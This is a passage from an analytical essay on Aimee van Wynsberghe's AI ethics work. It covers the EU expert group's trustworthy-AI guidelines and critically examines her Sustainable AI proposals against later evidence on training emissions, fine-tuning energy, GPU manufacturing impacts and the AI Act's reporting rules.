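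According to the European Commission, the group produced four documents before its mandate ended in July 2020. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came first, in April 2019, followed by 33 recommendations on policy and investment. After a trial of the guidelines, the group turned them into a checklist for developers to assess their own systems. Its last document applied the recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

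The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

1. Human agency and oversight
2. Technical robustness and safety
3. Privacy and data governance
4. Transparency
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental well-being
7. Accountability

The sixth requirement covers the resources and energy that an AI system uses, including during training, a subject van Wynsberghe later took up. But the whole group produced the guidelines, and her position as a rapporteur doesn't show that she wrote this part or any other.

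The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group and the best-known critic of its guidelines, called the process "ethics washing" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He meant that industry cultivates ethical debate to delay effective regulation. He complained that about half the members came from industry and only four were ethicists. Metzinger had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Other members objected to the term, and the published guidelines treat such uses only as "critical concerns". Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best text on the subject available anywhere.

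These two judgements are compatible, since a weak text can still be better than its rivals. Metzinger's worry about delay looks less convincing now, because the EU adopted a binding AI Act in 2024. The Act bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, so one of the lost red lines became law. The red line on autonomous weapons did not, because the Act excludes military systems. His complaint about the group's membership still stands, because an advisory group with so many members from industry was unlikely to recommend banning things that industry wanted to sell.

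The Act reflects the guidelines in two ways. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements as non-binding ethical principles that should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duties. Several of the requirements also have binding counterparts in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. Environmental well-being has much less legal force. The European Commission describes the group's work as central to its approach to AI. The HLEG is therefore the most influential body van Wynsberghe served on, although her own influence is hardest to measure there.

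### AI as a social experiment

Her own policy proposals are easier to identify in *Artificial Intelligence: From Ethics to Policy*, a study she wrote for the European Parliament in 2020. It concerns public bodies that want to use AI and the companies that supply them, and it treats the introduction of AI as a social experiment. She takes this idea from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and also applies it to robots in her chapter for von Braun and colleagues. There she argues that society has had little experience of living with robots, so some ethical problems will emerge only when people use them.

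The study's policy options reflect what an experiment on people normally needs, which is a clear purpose, safeguards and somebody who answers for it. Public bodies could require a "data hygiene certificate" for the data behind a system, and a clear statement of the system's goals before they deploy it. They could also carry out an ethical technology assessment to identify likely ethical problems, then publish an accountability report on how they dealt with them. A city that bought software to detect benefit fraud, for instance, would have a record of what it expected the software to do, which risks it had considered and who had accepted them.

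Such a record would help with the problem of many hands, because officials could no longer claim that nobody had made the decision. It would do less for the people in the experiment. Unlike volunteers in a medical trial, people who depend on benefits usually can't opt out of the software that checks their claims. The study recommends that organisations log their ethical decisions before deployment, but if deployment is a social experiment, some of the most important problems will appear only afterwards. The record would have to be updated while the system was in use, and somebody would need the power to switch the system off.

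## The case for counting the environmental costs of AI

In her 2020 study for the European Parliament, van Wynsberghe focused mainly on the people on whom public bodies use AI. She turned to the environment in *Sustainable AI* (2021), a short opinion paper in which she argued that AI ethics had neglected the energy use and carbon emissions behind AI systems, including those built for environmental purposes.

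### The argument

Van Wynsberghe divides AI ethics into three waves. The first was about what AI might do in the future, and she dismisses it as the ethics of "fanciful scenarios of robot uprisings". The second was about practical problems with machine learning, such as opaque algorithms, biased training data and facial recognition that invades privacy. The third, which she wanted to start, would be about environmental damage, with sustainable development as its central concern.

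This history separates the waves too neatly. Her example of the first wave, a chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with a bank's lending algorithm that discriminates by race, which is a typical second-wave problem. But the gap she pointed to was real. As far as she knew, nobody had yet written an academic article to define Sustainable AI.

Van Wynsberghe divided sustainable AI into AI for sustainability, such as using AI to bring clean energy to more people, and the sustainability of AI, which concerns AI's own environmental costs. She considered the second under-researched and underfunded.

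She takes the word "sustainable" from sustainable development, which means meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. With it come three tensions, which a model for forecasting floods can illustrate:

- **Innovation and the fair distribution of resources.** The money and electricity that go into the model could have met somebody else's needs.
- **Justice within and between generations.** The forecasts protect people alive today, while the emissions also burden people born later.
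- **Environment, society and economy.** The data centre brings a town jobs and tax revenue but may draw on its water supply.

Van Wynsberghe doesn't say how to resolve these tensions. Her main claim is that AI for sustainability "cannot be achieved without simultaneously addressing the sustainability of AI". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a model that prevents more carbon emissions than it causes helps the climate even if nobody measures either amount. The claim is more convincing if it means that nobody can tell whether a model has helped unless someone measures both. That weaker claim is enough to support most of her proposals.

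One of her supporting arguments is weaker. She contrasts the energy used to train a program to play the board game Go with the roughly 600 million people who lack modern electricity. But saving electricity at a data centre in Iowa wouldn't supply a village that has no grid connection. The comparison works better with money, which could pay for the connection.

### Taskforces, reports and a proportionality test

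Van Wynsberghe wants governments to set up Sustainable AI taskforces that consult experts and turn their advice into policy. Companies and public institutions would have to report the carbon emissions from all training and tuning of AI systems. Public funding would go to small firms that work on making AI itself sustainable.

She also proposes a "proportionality framework", which public and private institutions would use to judge whether a task justifies the environmental impact of training or tuning a model for it. Developers would have to use software such as Carbontracker, which predicts the emissions of a training run and lets the user stop it if the predicted emissions are too high. This would help most if the prediction came early, since a half-finished run has already produced emissions and may not have produced a usable model.

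The framework needs a way to measure a task's benefits and a rule for weighing them against its footprint, and van Wynsberghe provides neither. In her clearest example, she suggests that policy makers should not allow companies to tune a large language model to recruit staff or predict which employees are about to quit, because the environmental harm is too great for such a "menial" and ethically doubtful purpose.

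### The five-car estimate

The best-known figure in the paper, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e, comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019). That is about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. In her introduction, van Wynsberghe attributes these emissions to training a single language model. She later correctly adds that the figure includes neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of model designs to find a better one. Including the search makes the figure far larger, since Strubell and colleagues put one ordinary training run of the same kind of model at only 192 pounds.

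The estimate for the search was also far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the researchers who had run the search. Google had tested candidate designs using a smaller model, which cut the computation in each training step by a factor of 2.3, and smaller batches of data, which cut it by a further factor of eight. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that Google tested every design at full size. In an average American data centre, the search would have emitted 15.2 tonnes. With Google's own chips and data centre, it emitted 3.2 tonnes. The original estimate was 88 times higher.

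Google had an obvious interest in a low figure, but it also had the records and set out its calculation step by step. Patterson and colleagues admit that the original description of the search made the mistake easy to make. Van Wynsberghe could not have known about the correction, which appeared two months after the journal accepted her paper.

The search is a good test of the proportionality framework. Strubell and colleagues thought it had achieved very little, a gain of 0.1 points on a standard measure of translation quality. But according to Patterson and colleagues, the resulting design later saved 48.5 tonnes when Google trained its Meena chatbot.

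| Estimate of the search | Emissions (tonnes CO2e) | Car lifetimes | Meena's saving divided by the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues | 284 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Corrected, average US data centre | 15.2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Corrected, Google's data centre | 3.2 | 0.06 | 15 |

A regulator would probably have refused permission based on the first estimate but granted it based on either of the others. The saving also counts only if Google would otherwise have trained Meena with the older design, which nobody could have known when the search ran in 2018. The example therefore supports mandatory reporting better than it supports the framework, because the framework would have depended on a wrong estimate and an unforeseeable benefit.

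The underlying worry remains despite the correction. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, emitted 552 tonnes. That is nearly twice the mistaken figure, and it covers a single training run with no search. Van Wynsberghe also cites 96 tonnes for the Go program AlphaGo Zero, but this figure is harder to assess because she takes it from two news websites.

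### What "tuning" means

Van Wynsberghe's proposal on hiring relies on a second finding from Strubell and colleagues, that tuning a model emits more carbon than training it in the first place. She explains tuning as "re-purposing or refining" a model, but Strubell and colleagues mostly use the word for the search for good settings during development, in which researchers train a model again and again. They estimate that tuning a model for a new dataset takes 24 training jobs, so it naturally emits much more than a single job. Their case study, a language-processing system, took 4,789 jobs over about six months. One training run emitted 39 pounds of CO2e, and the whole project emitted 78,468 pounds.

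Developers now usually re-purpose a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. This uses much less energy than the original training. In *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Wang, Na, Strubell and colleagues (2023) measured the energy used by both on the same machines. Training BERT, a small language model, from scratch took about 368 kilowatt-hours. Fine-tuning it took between 0.008 and 0.94 kilowatt-hours, depending mainly on the amount of data, so the original training used as much energy as roughly 400 to 45,000 rounds of fine-tuning.

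At the top of that range, an employer who fine-tuned BERT every week to sort job applications would take seven and a half years to use as much energy as the original training. Each round would emit less than half a kilogram of CO2, about the same as driving a mile. There may be good fairness and privacy reasons to ban such software, but its carbon emissions add almost nothing to the case for a ban.

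Van Wynsberghe's claim that the environmental impact of constant tuning adds up is better supported. Wang and colleagues point out that far more people fine-tune models than train them from scratch, though they make no claims about models much larger than BERT. A policy on tuning would have to consider the combined impact, which a case-by-case proportionality test would miss.

### From carbon to copper

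Van Wynsberghe wrote in 2021 that society's use of AI is a choice. She developed this idea the next year in *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability*, written with Bolte and Vandemeulebroucke, two colleagues from her Bonn lab. They proposed that AI ethics start with whether society should want a system at all (desirability) rather than how to limit its harm (carefulness). In 2023 she and Sophia Falk, also at Bonn, applied similar scrutiny to AI for sustainability, because an application with a green purpose still needs energy, cooling water and mined metals.

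The concept widened further in *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, a 2025 handbook chapter by Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe. They count biased training data, surveillance and voter targeting among the ways AI is unsustainable. These are serious problems, but most of them belonged to the second wave in 2021. If "unsustainable" covers every harm AI does to society, the third wave loses the environmental focus that set it apart.

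The research with Falk on hardware is much more specific. In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) did a life-cycle assessment of the Nvidia A100, the processor that developers used most for training AI from 2020 until late 2023. Such an assessment adds up a product's impacts from mining to disposal. Cloud companies supplied broken cards, and the team took one apart, measured its components and used hot acid to expose the silicon inside some of them. They then ground up samples and analysed them chemically to identify the metals in them.

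To estimate the impact of training a model, they divided a card's lifetime impact by its total working hours and multiplied the result by the hours of training. They assumed that a card lasts three years and runs constantly at 400 watts. They applied this method to BLOOM, an open language model trained in France with 1.08 million processor hours, and to GPT-4, which they assumed took 57 million hours in Iowa. The GPT-4 figure comes from unofficial sources.

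They calculated 16 kinds of impact and compared most of them with a person's yearly "budget", an equal share of what the planet can bear. Four of the results for GPT-4 were:

| Impact | Main source | Yearly budgets of |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Electricity use (96.8%) | 11,522 people |
| Use of fossil resources | Electricity use (96.2%) | 3,943 people |
| Human toxicity (cancer) | Manufacturing (94.5%) | 708 people |
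| Use of minerals and metals | Manufacturing (71.2%) | 678 people |

The heatsink, which carries heat away from the chip, accounts for 91% of the cancer-related impact of making the card. It is 98% copper by weight, and mining and processing copper releases toxic substances. The chip and its memory, however, cause about 82% of the carbon emissions from manufacturing.

Falk and colleagues conclude that research on AI suffers from "carbon tunnel vision". Their evidence supports this only in part. The new measurements raised the estimated depletion of minerals and metals by about a third but barely changed the carbon figures, so earlier studies had missed some of the impact outside carbon. But on Falk and colleagues' own scale of yearly budgets, GPT-4's climate impact is 16 times its cancer-related impact, so a policy maker who could tackle only one of these would be right to start with carbon.

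The best reply is that an average over the world's population hides who is harmed. Greenhouse gases have the same effect on the climate wherever they come from, whereas toxic waste harms people near a mine or factory, who often get little benefit from AI. The study can't show how many people this affects or how badly, because its method doesn't record where the harm occurs. Falk and colleagues acknowledge this and call for assessments of particular places.

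The results also depend on the assumptions. If cards lasted one year instead of three, the cancer-related impact would roughly triple. When the team used chip data from another database, the chip's estimated climate impact changed by around 50%. The study leaves out servers, cooling, buildings and illegal dumping of electronic waste, so the true totals are probably higher.

In a companion study, *From FLOPs to Footprints*, Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-4 used up between 1,174 and 8,800 A100 processors, containing up to seven tons of toxic elements. The assumptions in *More than Carbon* imply about 2,170 processors, near the lower end of this range.

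### Growth, animals and the far future

Some critics think the term "Sustainable AI" does harm. In *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal*, Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel (2023) consider the distinction between the two branches important but in need of further work, and they warn that people can misuse the goal. For example, a company could halve the energy its model needs for each task, advertise the model as sustainable and then sell three times as much use of it. *Rethinking Sustainable AI* goes further and argues that enthusiasm for the idea co-opts genuine climate solutions and that a climate-friendly future needs a different path.

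Van Wynsberghe can reply that she never meant the term this way. She writes that Sustainable AI is not about how to sustain the development of AI, and the ethics of desirability allows society to reject a system altogether. But her proposals don't guard well against growth, because a proportionality test applies to one model at a time. A thousand models could each pass while their combined emissions kept rising. Only a limit on total emissions would prevent this, and she doesn't propose one.

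The evidence on growth supports the critics. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and other researchers calculated that using the best available model, chips and data centre could cut emissions from training a translation model 65-fold. *How Green Can AI Be?* (2024) found that the energy and environmental impact of training had grown exponentially, even after allowing for measures such as moving to places with cleaner electricity. The Falk study's figures for GPT-4 imply around 9,700 tonnes of CO2e, more than 15 times the estimate for GPT-3, although the two calculations cover different equipment. Patterson and colleagues conceded in 2021 that cheaper training might increase energy use by leading more people to train models.

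Andrea Owe and Seth Baum made a more philosophical objection in 2021. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they argue that sustainability only means that something can continue, whether that thing is good, bad or neutral. The usual definitions are about human needs, so they don't treat nonhumans as worth sustaining for their own sake. Owe and Baum also suggest optimization as a more ambitious goal, since a society could sustain itself for millennia and still be much worse than it might have been. *The ethics of sustainable AI* (2023) makes a similar case for animals, on the grounds that they too can suffer.

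Suppose a copper mine poisons a river that nobody fishes in or drinks from. The definition of sustainable development that van Wynsberghe adopts makes it hard to say what is wrong with this unless people might need the river later. Her own definition of Sustainable AI does mention "ecological integrity", which may be broad enough to cover the fish, and the life-cycle study counts damage to freshwater life as a separate impact. She could therefore accept that harm to nonhumans matters in itself without changing her position much.

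The far future is harder for van Wynsberghe to address, because she includes future generations but doesn't say how many, or how to weigh their interests against present needs. Optimization would require an answer, and it could also justify very high emissions now for an enormous benefit later. Regulators have no reliable way to estimate such benefits, so they at least have a good reason to prefer her more modest goal.

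### Energy reporting since 2021

Van Wynsberghe's proposals target training and tuning, but much of AI's energy use comes afterwards, when people use the models. Patterson and colleagues cited an Nvidia estimate that this later use accounted for 80 to 90% of the machine learning workload. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies everyday use as a primary source of energy demand and emissions over a model's lifetime. AI agents add to this demand because they run a model repeatedly to complete one task. Van Wynsberghe includes use in her definition of Sustainable AI, but the mandatory reports she proposes would not cover it.

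Google reported in August 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. At that rate, about 95 billion prompts would use as much electricity as the processors that trained GPT-4, on the Falk study's assumptions. This median is a poor guide to the electricity used for long tasks, images or video. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this consumption.

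*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) found that the environmental impact of making Nvidia's workstation graphics cards rose steadily between 2013 and 2025. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, recommends that developers report the environmental impact of a whole research project, including failed attempts, and not just the final training run. Strubell and colleagues did this for their own system in 2019.

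The EU's AI Act partly adopts the idea of mandatory reporting. Providers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, and may base an estimate on the computing resources used. Most open-source models are exempt. Regulators can request this documentation, but providers don't have to publish it. A hospital or city council that wanted to apply van Wynsberghe's proportionality test would therefore still have to ask the provider for the figures. The Act doesn't require the test or set any limit on emissions.
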